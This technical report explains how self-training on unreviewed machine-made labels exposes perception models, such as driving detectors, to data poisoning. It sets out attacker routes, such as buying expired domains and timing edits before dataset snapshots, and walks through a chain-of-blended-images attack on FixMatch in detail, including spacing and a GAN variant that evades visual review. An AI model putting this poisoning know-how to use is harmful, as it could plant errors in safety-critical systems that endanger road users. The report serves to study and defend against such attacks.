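# Data poisoning through self-training on unreviewed data in perception models

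## How perception models come to train on data nobody has checked

A perception model turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, typically a set of boxes marked "vehicle", "pedestrian" or "cyclist". The readings may be camera images or point clouds from a LiDAR, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses. Cars, robots and fixed cameras run such models, which learn from very large numbers of examples. Developers used to pay people to label those examples. Increasingly they use another model to do it, and in some pipelines no person checks the labels. This matters for security because an attacker who inserts or alters training samples can change what the model learns, an attack known as data poisoning.

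A small research project in Munich trained detectors on labels nobody had checked. Finkbeiner, Buettner and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform*, wanted detectors that work from a cyclist's viewpoint but had no labels for their LiDAR recordings from a bicycle. They ran the recordings through several detectors already trained on car datasets, merged the proposed boxes, linked them from frame to frame with a tracker, and saved the result as labels. 941 frames with 16,345 boxes went into training, and nobody corrected any of them. A person checked only the 86 test frames, which come from three recordings of 15 seconds each. The annotator started from the machine's boxes and fixed them, so any error the annotator overlooked would count as truth.

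The labels were mediocre, scoring 63.9% against the checked test frames on mean average precision, a measure that penalizes both missed objects and false detections. They missed cyclists most often. Yet all four detectors trained on them outperformed the labels, scoring between 71.8% and 77.2%, up from between 48.4% and 63.5% before training. This improvement is an argument for the practice, and it explains why developers accept labels they know to be flawed.

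A detector that accidentally misses one cyclist behind a pole will probably catch the next one, and training can smooth out such scattered errors. An attacker's errors are different because they all teach the model the same mistake. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, make this distinction for datasets collected from the web. Large models tolerate a lot of random label noise, but a tiny amount of deliberate noise is enough to plant a specific mistake.

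### Labels that a model has guessed

Labelled data pairs each sample with an answer, such as a class name or a box, while unlabelled data consists of the recordings alone. Unreviewed data means training samples whose content and labels no person has checked. The Munich training set has plenty of labels but is still unreviewed. Once machine-made labels are in the file, little distinguishes them from human ones. In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025) gave their machine-labelled data the same structure as human-labelled data so that existing training software would accept either.

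A pseudo-label is a model's prediction that training treats as a true label. Self-training means training a model on pseudo-labels from itself or an earlier model. Semi-supervised learning combines a small labelled set with a large unlabelled one, and its best-known methods use pseudo-labels for the unlabelled part. In self-supervised learning, the model uses no class labels and learns features from unlabelled data through a task made from the data itself, such as predicting the next frame.

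In many pipelines, a teacher model produces the labels or other training signals that a student model learns from. The teacher can be large and slow because it never has to run inside the vehicle. Auto-labelling applies this at industrial scale: a large model labels recorded sensor data offline, often using several sensors and future frames. Future frames help a great deal because if a van hides a cyclist who reappears two seconds later, the model can go back and label the cyclist in the frames where the van hid them.

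The main attraction of unreviewed machine labels is their low cost. Griffin and colleagues, most of them at the data-tools company Voxel51, calculated the cost of labelling the 70,000 training images in Berkeley DeepDrive, a driving dataset. People would need about 2,500 hours, and a commercial annotation service would charge $46,327. One rented graphics processor labelled the images in 19 minutes for 29 cents. But the machine labels differed substantially from the human ones, with a best F1 score of 0.499 on the driving images, where 1 means perfect agreement.

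That best score came at a confidence threshold of 0.05, which is very permissive. The threshold is the predicted probability above which a pipeline accepts a pseudo-label. Griffin and colleagues warn against high thresholds because they leave too many objects without a label. Developers who follow this advice are tuning the threshold for useful labels, and the result doesn't show how well that threshold would keep out an attacker's samples.

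Having people review all the unlabelled data, the obvious remedy, would remove the reason for using it, as Carlini (2021) points out in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*. The gap between 29 cents and $46,327 suggests how strong the pressure to skip review is, and that pressure has grown since 2021. Carlini's victim still had a small labelled set. By September 2026, *Drones as Annotators* (2026) had described a family of LiDAR methods that start with no manual labels. They pick out candidate objects from cues such as motion and point density, then refine them by repeated self-training.

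### One image through the FixMatch rule

Most studies of poisoned semi-supervised learning test their attacks on FixMatch or a close relative, so its arithmetic is worth following once. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, train a classifier by minimising a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model currently is. The loss has two parts:

> total loss = supervised loss + λ × unlabelled loss

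The supervised loss for each labelled image is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the true class, so a confident correct answer adds almost nothing to the loss. The weight λ sets how much the unlabelled images count, and Sohn and colleagues set it to 1.

An unlabelled image has no true class to compare with, and FixMatch supplies a substitute in three steps:

1. Make a weakly altered copy of the image, for instance by flipping it or shifting it by up to 12.5%, and compute the model's class probabilities for that copy.
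2. Take the class with the highest probability. If that probability reaches the threshold τ, keep the class as the pseudo-label ŷ. Otherwise the image adds nothing to the loss in this round.
3. Make a strongly altered copy, with heavy distortion and a blanked-out patch, and train the model to predict ŷ for it.

For one image *u* this gives

> loss(*u*) = −log *p*(ŷ | strong copy of *u*), if *p*(ŷ | weak copy of *u*) ≥ τ; otherwise 0

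and the unlabelled loss is the average over all unlabelled images in the batch, rejected ones included. In most of their experiments τ was 0.95, and each batch held 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images.

Suppose a camera crop shows a cyclist and, using invented probabilities, the model gives 0.97 to "cyclist", 0.02 to "pedestrian" and 0.01 to "vehicle" on the weak copy. Since 0.97 exceeds the 0.95 threshold, "cyclist" becomes the pseudo-label. On the strong copy, the model gives "cyclist" only 0.60. The image's loss is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51, and it adds 0.51/448, roughly 0.001, to the unlabelled loss. Training then adjusts the model to raise that 0.60. At 0.90, the image's loss would be about 0.11. If the model had given its top class only 0.90 on the weak copy, it would have learned nothing from the image in that round.

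If the crop really shows a pedestrian and the model still gives 0.97 to "cyclist", every number above stays the same, because the unlabelled loss doesn't include the true class. Training therefore reinforces confident mistakes as well as confident correct predictions. The method used by Sohn and colleagues relies on confident predictions being mostly right, and it worked very well on ordinary data. In 2020 it reached 94.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with only 250 labelled images. An attacker tries to supply images on which the model is confident and wrong, or confident and right for a reason that will later mislead it.

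### What companies say about their labels

Driving companies now describe this kind of training openly. Kodiak, which had 28 trucks running without a person in the cab at the end of March 2026, now trains most of its models primarily on auto-labels (Shrivastava, 2026, writing for Kodiak in *How We Build AI That Succeeds In Navigating The Complexity Of The Real World*). A large teacher model, which can use future frames, generates the labels, and an efficient student model learns from them.

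Shrivastava also warns that the loop may reinforce the current models' failures. Kodiak uses a smaller set of human-labelled data to correct such errors. The post does not say how large that set is, or whether anyone samples the auto-labels before training. The set can correct only the mistakes that show up in it, so an attacker would try to plant a mistake that does not appear there.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, trains large teacher models and distils them into smaller students, which learn from the teachers' outputs, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One pair drives, another simulates, and a third, the Critic, evaluates the driving and flags poor behaviour. The Critic's teacher also helps to build evaluation datasets automatically, so some of the test data comes from a model too. All three pairs derive from the same foundation model, so a flaw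 in that model could in principle affect both the driving and its evaluation, although a separate validation layer in the car checks each planned path.

A later post, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), describes the company's improvement loop. Automated systems and rider feedback identify driving that needs work. Waymo extracts the relevant data, categorises it with "advanced auto-labelers", retrains the models, and validates them in simulation and then against its safety framework. Engineers concentrate on the hardest cases, and expert judgement contributes to deployment decisions, but Waymo does not say whether anyone reviews the labels.

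Engineers call such a loop a data flywheel. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm define it in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) as a pipeline that finds wrong predictions or labels in a running product, sends them back for relabelling, retrains the model and deploys it again. They acknowledge that auto-labelling models make errors, and that human review is slow because nobody can predict where the errors will be. Their pipeline therefore checks annotations automatically with another pair of pre-trained vision models, but they still want experts to verify difficult scenes, such as those with bad weather or several road users blocking each other from view. An ordinary-looking scene would presumably get only the automatic check.

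Some companies sell machine-generated labels. *Closing the Ground-Truth Gap in Physical AI* (Yuan, 2026) offers other developers 3D labels from PlusAI, a maker of self-driving trucks. PlusAI validates the labels against its own driving system "rather than human judgment alone", and reports that about 98% meet its internal quality standard on the first attempt. Yuan does not say whether people or software apply that standard, but does say that human experts refine a different product, which records the reasons behind driving decisions.

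Aurora, another self-driving truck company, involves people more directly in labelling. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (Chen, Khaitan and Djuric, 2026) describes two uses for auto-labels. They can give human labellers a proposed box to adjust, or they can serve directly as training labels "if some loss of quality is acceptable". The paper's method is meant for the first use, and it was tested on internal data that a team of professional labellers had labelled. The paper also gives evidence that human labels can be inaccurate. When other traffic hid much of a vehicle, a model that recognised its make and looked up the factory dimensions was sometimes more accurate than the initial human-drawn box.

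Although the practice is well documented, none of the posts from Waymo, Kodiak and PlusAI gives the share of training labels that a person sees. A company may well audit samples of its labels and see no reason to mention it in a blog post, but outsiders cannot work out how much unreviewed data went into any of these products.

### The vocabulary of attacks

The standard definitions come from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, and from research surveys. The table applies them to one invented case, in which an attacker wants a traffic-sign classifier to report stop signs where there are none.

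| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Learned behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern | The model reads ordinary signs correctly but outputs "stop" for any sign with a small patch on it |
| Trigger | The pattern or object that activates the backdoor | The patch |
| Target class | The class that the attacker wants the model to output | "Stop" |
| Dirty-label attack | Poisoning in which the attacker also changes labels or boxes | The attacker puts the patch on speed-limit signs and relabels them "stop" |
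| Clean-label attack | Poisoning in which every poisoned sample still carries its correct label | The attacker puts the patch on real stop signs and leaves the label alone |
| Poisoning rate | The share of a stated dataset that the attacker controls | 100 poisoned images among 50,000 make 0.2% |
| Attack success rate | The share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class | Of 1,000 patched signs that are not stop signs, the model labels 850 "stop": 85% |

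A backdoor affects any input that contains the trigger, while targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one chosen input. Both are hard to notice because they leave the model's behaviour on other inputs largely intact. NIST observes that when poisoning degrades a model's overall performance, developers can usually detect it by monitoring accuracy. A backdoored model can still score well because the test set doesn't contain the trigger.

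The first backdoor study, BadNets in 2017, used a dirty-label attack, which put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels. Someone who can only add unlabelled images cannot change labels. *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr, 2023) showed that this weaker attacker can still plant a backdoor through a clean-label attack, which succeeded more than 80% of the time in most tests. A reviewer who only compared each picture with its label would find nothing wrong with the poisoned samples.

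The poisoning rate and the attack success rate both depend on which samples are counted. Suppose an attacker controls 1,000 of 100,000 unlabelled samples, and the developer also has 900,000 reviewed ones. The poisoning rate is 1% of the unlabelled data and 0.1% of the whole training set, and either figure is correct if its denominator is stated. In their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define the attack success rate over all test inputs, while Shejwalkar and colleagues leave out those that already belong to the target class. With ten equally common classes, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would score 10% under the survey's definition and 0% under Shejwalkar and colleagues' definition. For detectors, the survey uses the share of triggered inputs on which the intended misbehaviour occurs, such as a missed pedestrian.

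### The attacker's ways in

According to NIST, poisoning is hard to carry out because it requires control over the training process. Unreviewed data makes it easier, because the attacker only needs to put samples where a person or an automated system will collect them.

Web scraping is the route that researchers have measured best. Anyone can upload pictures and hope that a scraper finds them, as Carlini assumed in 2021. Two years later, Carlini and colleagues described an attack that doesn't rely on chance. Many web-scale datasets are lists of image addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images afresh. Some of the listed domains have expired, and whoever buys one can replace the images the curator saw with new ones, which is called split-view poisoning. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought control over between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets, and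 $60 would have covered 0.01% of LAION-400M, a widely used collection. The buyer controls the images but not the captions, much like an attacker who poisons unlabelled data.

Six of the ten datasets have since adopted the integrity checks that Carlini and colleagues recommended. These checks use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, to detect changes made since the curator listed it, but they cannot detect a file that was already harmful. In joint guidance, the NSA (2025) and partner agencies in four countries still describe expired domains as a viable route for attackers with few resources.

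Third-party and crowd-sourced data exposes a model to contributors' mistakes and to attackers who tamper with the source. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles on a known schedule, so an attacker can make an edit just before a snapshot and have it preserved even if a moderator removes it minutes later. According to the NSA guidance, an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia is text, but the same weakness would apply to any crowd-sourced dataset collected on a predictable date. Bought data has a different weakness, because the customer has to trust checks that somebody else carried out. The guidance advises buyers to consider demanding a formal certificate that the data contains nothing known to be compromised.

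Manufacturers collect recordings from customers' cars, which they no longer control. Abbaspour and colleagues cite Rivian, which uses LiDAR point clouds from customers' cars, and Tesla, which had collected more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026. An owner who tampers with one car's sensors, or just chooses what to drive past, has a tiny influence on such a collection. The owner's influence on the training set depends on which recordings the company selects.

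The remaining route requires no access to any computer. A recording vehicle captures whatever stands beside the road, so an attacker can put an object there. Researchers have shown that physical objects such as sunglasses, stickers, T-shirts and Post-it notes can act as triggers. Abbasi and colleagues add that these triggers are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. This matters a good deal on a road, where the attacker chooses neither the camera angle nor the weather. The attacker would also need the object to appear in enough recordings to affect the model.

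The real-world poisoning cases that NIST listed in March 2025 involve Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal, a service to which people submit suspicious files. In all three, the attackers sent in their samples after the system's release, counting on the operator to keep updating it with new data. None of the three is a perception system, but a data flywheel also keeps updating a perception model with new data after release.

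## How a false label spreads through unlabelled examples and becomes confident

An attacker who can only add unlabelled images has to get the developer's model to produce the false label. In 2021 Carlini found a way to do this for one chosen image. The attacker adds a series of images that change gradually from one the model will label correctly to the one the attacker wants mislabelled. As training goes on, the label of the first image spreads along the series until it reaches the last.

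### A chain of blended images

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label one particular photograph of a frog "bird". The photograph is the victim image and "bird" is the target class. The attacker also needs a source image, which is a picture of a bird from the developer's small labelled set, where it carries its correct label. Mixing the two images pixel by pixel gives the links of the chain:

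> blend(α) = (1 − α) × source + α × victim

The blend is the bird picture at α = 0 and the frog picture at α = 1. A pixel with brightness 200 in the bird picture and 100 in the frog picture has brightness 175 in the blend at α = 0.25. The attacker adds a few dozen blends and the frog picture to the unlabelled data, then waits for the developer to train the model.

With FixMatch, training then goes as follows:

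1. The model learns the labelled images, including the bird.
2. Neural networks usually give similar outputs for similar inputs, and training on altered copies strengthens this tendency. The blend closest to the bird therefore also gets "bird", with growing confidence.
3. Once that confidence reaches the threshold, FixMatch takes "bird" as the blend's pseudo-label and trains on it.
4. This raises the model's confidence in "bird" for the next blend, which crosses the threshold in its turn. The process repeats until the frog has the label too.

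The early images in the chain look like a bird, so their pseudo-labels are correct. Later in the chain, the images become more frog than bird, but the loss has no term that detects where this happens.

To check this account, Carlini saved the model's predictions after every epoch, or round of training. In the run he plotted, all the inserted images started at a probability of 10% for the target class, which is the chance level for ten classes. After about ten epochs, the model classified the source image correctly. It then assigned the target class to the blends one by one, moving towards the victim image, which began to change class around epoch 80. The attack needs the whole chain because a lone unlabelled image near the boundary between two classes would normally get its correct label and barely move that boundary.

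Self-training can also carry labels across a gradual change for good purposes. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) tried to adapt a classifier for nearly upright handwritten digits to digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Self-training directly on the strongly rotated digits gave 33.0% accuracy, while self-training on gradually increasing angles gave 87.9%. Accuracy was only 33.5% when the intermediate sets instead mixed nearly upright and strongly rotated digits in changing proportions, with no angles in between. Gradual rotation worked because each image had close neighbours that the model could already label. Carlini's attacker supplies a series of such neighbours that leads into the wrong class.

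Errors can also grow without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues proved that when the data change gradually, the loss can double every two rounds of self-training in the worst case, even with unlimited unlabelled data. On their scale from 0 to 1, a starting loss of 0.01 could reach 0.5 within 14 rounds. If the data do not change between rounds, the loss can grow only linearly.

### Where the links have to go

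An attacker who controls 0.1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images can place 50 of them along the chain. If two neighbouring blends are too far apart, the label won't spread from one to the other. Carlini compared eleven ways of spacing the blends, running eight attacks with each. A density function ρ(α) describes the spacing, with higher values where there are more blends around that α.

The best choice was ρ(α) = 1.5 − α, which places blends three times as densely at the source end as at the victim end. Out of 50 blends, about seven fall in the first tenth of the chain and three in the last tenth. This spacing succeeded in seven of eight attacks at 0.1%, compared with four of eight for even spacing.

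With ρ(α) = (1 − α)², none of the eight attacks worked. The label typically spread as far as α = 0.9 and then stopped. This function places only 0.1% of the blends in the last tenth of the chain, so with 50 blends that section is almost always empty. With ρ(α) = α, the blends are instead sparse near the source, and the label usually stalled there. Whenever it got past α = 0.25, it reached the end of the chain, and three of the eight attacks succeeded.

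Spacing matters much less when the attacker has more images. At 0.5% of the unlabelled data, or 250 images, all eleven functions succeeded at least six times out of eight. In Carlini's tests, a single chain always did better than the same number of images divided among several chains from different source images. Some attacks still stopped partway. The model's label assignments stopped changing after a certain point in training, and Carlini could not explain why some chains had not finished by then.

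### How often it worked

Carlini ran the main tests on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. SVHN contains 604,388 images of house numbers. STL-10 has 1,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled photographs. Its unlabelled images come from a slightly different distribution than its labelled ones, which makes it the closest of the three to data collected in practice. The tests covered FixMatch and two slightly older methods, MixMatch and UDA, which also train on the model's own predictions. Each cell in the table gives the number of successes in eight attacks, each with a randomly chosen source image and victim image.

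| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.1% | CIFAR-10, 0.5% | SVHN, 0.1% | SVHN, 0.5% | STL-10, 0.1% | STL-10, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| UDA | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 | not run | not run |
| FixMatch | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

On average, the attack succeeded 67% of the time with 0.1% of the unlabelled data poisoned and 91% of the time with 0.5%. The models kept their usual test accuracy. For comparison, a leading clean-label attack of the time on ordinary supervised training poisoned 1% of the labelled data to get one CIFAR-10 image misclassified.

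With only eight trials per cell, seven successes are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 47% and almost 100%. Carlini also tested MixMatch on SVHN twice with what appear to be the same settings (40 labels and 0.1% poisoning) and got four successes once and six the other time, which gives some indication of the noise. There were so few trials because each took a lot of compute. A single FixMatch run took 20 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10 and more than five days on STL-10.

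In a much larger experiment, Carlini paired 40 source images with 40 victim images and trained a separate FixMatch model for each of the 1,600 pairs, using half the unlabelled data and a quarter of the usual training time. The poisoning rate stayed at 0.1%, which now meant only 25 images. The attack succeeded for 51% of the pairs. The shorter training probably explains much of the drop, since the false label needs time to spread to the end of the chain.

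Success depended heavily on the target class, ranging from 85% for "bird" or "cat" to 25% for "horse". The victim's true class made little difference. Success varied even more between individual images than between classes. Some source images could poison almost any victim, and attacks on some victim images almost never worked. Carlini tried several times to explain this and failed.

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) looked at targeted poisoning more generally and found that a trained model's final confidence in an image's true class did not predict how hard that image was to poison. A measure based on the model's predictions throughout training did predict it on CIFAR-10, but not consistently on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes. The measure was also of little use at a poisoning rate of 1%, where the attacks were easy anyway. A developer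 therefore cannot assume that the images a finished model classifies most confidently are the hardest to poison.

### What the attacker has to know

The attack as described requires at least one image from the developer's labelled set. Carlini first tried to avoid this requirement by starting the chain from an arbitrary picture of the target class. The model then gave both ends of the chain the same label, but usually one that was wrong for both. A blended image in the middle had happened to cross the confidence threshold first, labelled as a third class, and that label spread in both directions.

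Carlini's remedy was to add more chains connecting the starting picture to further images, which made the starting picture more likely to get its correct label. With 1% of the unlabelled data poisoned, 24 of 48 attacks then produced the target class, and 17 of 48 did at 0.5%. The victim image still got a wrong label in every one of these runs, which might be enough for an attacker who only needs a car to fail to recognise a pedestrian.

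The attack is much easier when developers continue training from an existing model whose weights the attacker has. The attacker can search for a slightly altered version of the victim image that this model already assigns to the target class. Only a very short chain of examples then separates that image from the victim. When Carlini poisoned 0.1% of the unlabelled data this way, the label spread very quickly and the attack succeeded in eight of ten trials. A company that repeatedly retrains its deployed model works in a similar way, although its weights are usually secret.

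A blend that is half bird and half frog looks like a double exposure, so a person skimming the data would spot it and throw it out without needing to know the correct label. Carlini therefore built a second version with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that produces realistic images from lists of numbers. Blending those lists instead of the pixels gives intermediate pictures that don't look like double exposures. This version succeeded in nine of ten trials, but at a poisoning rate of 1%, ten times the lowest rate in the main tests. Carlini's own defence, which monitors predictions during training, separated the poisoned images from the clean ones in every task he tried.

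Other limits matter more for perception on the road. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels on a side and STL-10 images 96, and the classifier had only 1.4 million parameters. All the tests used one label per image, whereas a driving system has to find many objects in a large scene. The attacker must also have the exact image at the end of the chain in advance, and Carlini counted a success only when the model misclassified that image. A moving camera almost never records the same image twice, and Carlini's results don't show how far the error extends to slightly different views of the same frog. Backdoors don't depend on one exact image, because they tie the error to a trigger that can appear in new images.

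### Why better methods were easier to poison

Carlini expected semi-supervised learning methods to become more vulnerable to poisoning as they improved. He attacked seven methods on CIFAR-10, each trained with 250 labelled examples, by poisoning 0.2% of the unlabelled data. The attack worked more than 80% of the time against FixMatch, UDA and MixMatch, but rarely against the four older methods, which reached at best about 60% accuracy.

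Among the three newer methods, too, higher accuracy went with more successful attacks. On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, FixMatch reached about 95% accuracy, while Sohn and colleagues measured about 89% for MixMatch. Summed over all datasets and poisoning rates, including the 0.2% runs, Carlini's main results show 67 successes in 72 attacks on FixMatch and 50 in 72 on MixMatch.

Carlini explains that better methods are easier to poison because they extract more from unlabelled data. A method that barely uses such data gains little from it and is hard to mislead with it. FixMatch gets most of its accuracy by spreading labels from a few labelled images to similar unlabelled ones, and the attack uses the same process to spread a false label.

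To test further whether more accurate methods are more vulnerable, Carlini weakened the three newer methods, using a slightly smaller model and fewer training steps, until their accuracy fell to between 70% and 80%. The attack then succeeded less often. However, fewer training steps also give the false label less time to spread along the chain, which weakens this evidence. In the 1,600-pair experiment, the attack also succeeded less often after shorter training. Carlini acknowledges that he might have unintentionally designed the attack to suit the newer methods, but he considers this unlikely because the attack is so simple.

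Extra labels also raise accuracy, but they often made the models less vulnerable. Going from 40 to 4,000 labelled images on CIFAR-10 cut successful attacks from five in eight to one in eight for MixMatch, and from five to two for UDA. A model with more labelled examples has less to guess. But seven in eight attacks on FixMatch succeeded whether it had 40, 250 or 4,000 labels, and on SVHN the changes were small for all three methods. Reliance on guessed labels therefore seems to make a model vulnerable, and a hundred times more labels may not be enough to end that reliance. The FixMatch result suggests that a modest reviewed dataset may not protect a large unreviewed one.

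### Why the wrong label becomes confident

Training on hard pseudo-labels pushes the model's confidence that a mislabelled frog is a "bird" much higher than, say, 55%. Later software could have treated a prediction that uncertain with caution.

A classifier first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. It then turns the logits *z* into probabilities *p* that add up to 1. Training compares these with target probabilities *q*, using a loss called cross-entropy:

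> loss = −Σ *q*ₖ log *p*ₖ

The gradient, which tells training how to adjust each logit, has a very simple form:

> gradient for the logit of class *k* = *p*ₖ − *q*ₖ

Training moves each logit opposite to its gradient, so a class's logit falls when the model gives that class more probability than the target does, and rises when it gives less.

If the target is a soft label, meaning the model's own predicted probabilities, then *q* equals *p* for every class, every gradient is zero, and the model learns nothing from the image. Kumar and colleagues give this as the reason self-training on soft labels may never change a model at all. Soft labels did help slightly in their experiments, but on the rotated digits they gave 44.1% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for hard labels.

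A hard pseudo-label sets the target to 1 for the chosen class and 0 for all others. The gradient for the chosen class's logit is then *p* − 1, which is negative whenever *p* is below 1. Training therefore raises that logit and lowers the others, even if the label is false.

Take two classes, "bird" and "frog", and an image for which the model gives "bird" 0.95. The difference between the two logits is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.944. The gradient is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05 for "bird" and 0.05 − 0 = +0.05 for "frog". To keep the example simple, let training change the logits directly, with a step size of 1. The "bird" logit rises by 0.05 and the "frog" logit falls by 0.05, so the difference grows to 3.044. The new probability of "bird" is

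> 1 / (1 + e^(−3.044)) ≈ 0.9545

After ten such updates, the probability is about 0.975. The updates get smaller as the probability grows, since the gradient at 0.99 is only −0.01, but they always raise it. In a real network, all images share the same weights, so training on other images can counteract these updates.

FixMatch takes the pseudo-label from a weakly augmented copy of the image and the gradient from a strongly augmented one. If the model gives "bird" 0.97 on the weak copy and 0.60 on the strong copy, a soft target produces a gradient of 0.60 − 0.97 = −0.37, and a hard target produces 0.60 − 1 = −0.40. These are nearly equal at first, but the soft target's gradient falls to zero once the strong copy reaches 0.97, while the hard target keeps pushing the probability towards 1.

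In *Do not trust what you trust*, Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) found that, after some training, the model gave both copies the same class for more than 80% of the unlabelled images it accepted. For those images, training increases whichever probability is already the largest. The effect is strongest where the strong copy's prediction is least certain. At a probability of 0.50, the gradient is −0.50. They argue that this makes early mistakes hard to undo.

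On one class of STL-10, FreeMatch, a method related to FixMatch, made mistakes with far higher confidence than a model trained only on labelled images. FreeMatch gave wrong classes logits of nearly 12.5, compared with up to about 7.5 for the other model.

Similar images with correct labels can offset an accidental error by pulling the shared weights the other way. In the chain attack, the victim's closest neighbours are blends already labelled "bird", so they reinforce the error.

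### A right 0.96 and a wrong 0.96

A confidence threshold cannot separate true pseudo-labels from false ones with the same confidence. If the model gives an image of a bird and an image of a frog both 0.96 for "bird", a threshold of 0.95 admits both and one of 0.97 excludes both.

A high threshold can still be useful if confident predictions are usually right, which depends on the model's calibration. In a well-calibrated model, 96% of the predictions made with 0.96 confidence are correct. Researchers measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, where 0% is perfect.

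On harder datasets, the gap between confidence and accuracy is large even without an attacker. *CalibrateMix* (Rahman, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested FixMatch and its relative FlexMatch on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Fewer than 65% of predictions made with more than 90% confidence were correct. Late in training, more than 13% of the unlabelled data was still being used with a wrong pseudo-label. With 25 labels per class, FixMatch's calibration error was 21.19%, compared with 6.77% for a fully supervised model. On CIFAR-10, the error was much smaller, at 5.42% with only four labels per class.

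Mishra and colleagues found the same pattern a year earlier with a different type of network. Their FixMatch model's calibration error on CIFAR-100 also fell with more labels, from 27.77% with 200 labels in total to 13.45% with 400.

*When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (2021) found that pseudo-labels improved calibration on some datasets and worsened it on others. It used a simpler procedure than the later studies did. An initial classifier labels the unlabelled data, and a final one learns from the result. The later methods keep producing new pseudo-labels throughout training, which gives errors more opportunity to reinforce themselves.

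Two groups have reduced this overconfidence, both using clean data. Rahman and colleagues mix easy labelled images with difficult unlabelled ones, and difficult labelled images with easy unlabelled ones, so that the model also learns from targets split between two classes. This cut FixMatch's calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 21.19% to 12.68%. Mishra and colleagues penalise large gaps between logits, which cut calibration error in their experiments from 27.77% to 21.56%.

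Better calibration probably wouldn't stop a targeted attack by itself, because calibration is an average over ordinary data. Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong about 4% of the images it labels with 0.96 confidence. Among 10,000 such images, 400 would have false labels, and Carlini's attacker needed 50 well-chosen images. The labels on those 50 are also mostly reasonable at first, because the chain starts with an image of a real bird.

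### What test accuracy fails to show

Carlini's attack did not show up in test accuracy. *C-Score* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that test accuracy can also stay fairly steady when half of the unlabelled images belong to none of the classes the model is learning. Nobody had designed these images to mislead the model, so the study concerns contamination rather than attacks.

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 with 40 labels. Chen and colleagues kept all 50,000 ordinary unlabelled images and added images from elsewhere, up to an equal number. They trained four methods with five random seeds each and recorded several internal measurements. The most sensitive was the class concentration index. It takes the average probability that the model assigns to each class over a batch of unlabelled images and measures how far these averages are from equal:

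> index = Σ *p̄*ₖ ln(*K* × *p̄*ₖ)

Here *K* is the number of classes and *p̄*ₖ is the average for class *k*. With ten classes, the index is 0 if the model divides its predictions equally among all ten, 0.69 if it divides them equally among only five, and 2.30 if it assigns them all to one.

When house-number images from SVHN made up half the unlabelled data, FixMatch's accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.3% to 70.5%, but its concentration index nearly quadrupled, from 0.14 to 0.55. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 43.2% to 39.2% while the index rose from 0.16 to 1.43. The model was assigning the irrelevant images to a few classes, which someone monitoring only accuracy might have missed.

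Chen and colleagues interpret the higher index as hidden degradation of the model, but the house numbers themselves could explain part of the increase. They compute the index over the whole unlabelled batch, and half of that batch is now house numbers. If the model puts most of these into two or three classes, the index rises even if the model treats ordinary photographs the same as before.

Accuracy sometimes fell too. With the same house numbers, FlexMatch dropped from 79.2% to 69.4%. CIFAR-100 pictures, which resemble the images in the real task, did more damage, lowering FlexMatch to 64.3% and FixMatch to 62.5%. Photographs of textures appeared harmless, and Chen and colleagues attribute this to the confidence threshold. However, they had enough texture images for only 10% contamination, and at that level CIFAR-100 pictures hardly affected FixMatch either. The runs also had only about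 a twentieth of the training steps that Sohn and colleagues used, and accuracy often varied by four or five percentage points between seeds.

Chen and colleagues compared how often added and ordinary images passed the threshold. At 50% contamination with house numbers, FixMatch accepted the added images at about 3% of the rate for ordinary ones. This filters random junk effectively, but if 90% of ordinary images passed, about 1,260 of the 50,000 house numbers would pass too. That is about 25 times as many images as Carlini's attacker inserted into CIFAR-10, and an attacker also chooses images that are likely to pass.

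### Confidence in models after poisoning

Few researchers have measured how confident a poisoned model is in its planted errors. Carlini plotted the rising probabilities for a single FixMatch run, but counted an attack as successful whenever the model assigned the victim image to the target class, regardless of probability, and did not report calibration. The calibration studies by Mishra, Rahman and their colleagues involved no poisoning. The main reasons to expect planted errors to be confident are therefore the gradient and the behaviour of ordinary mistakes.

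Backdoors in supervised models provide some more direct evidence. *Confidence Matters* (2022) reports that when a backdoor reached an attack success rate of 85%, the model's average confidence on the poisoned training images was 0.95, 3.3% higher than on clean images. Confidence rose with the poisoning rate. An attacker can reduce the difference by poisoning fewer samples, so unusually high confidence would be an unreliable warning sign.

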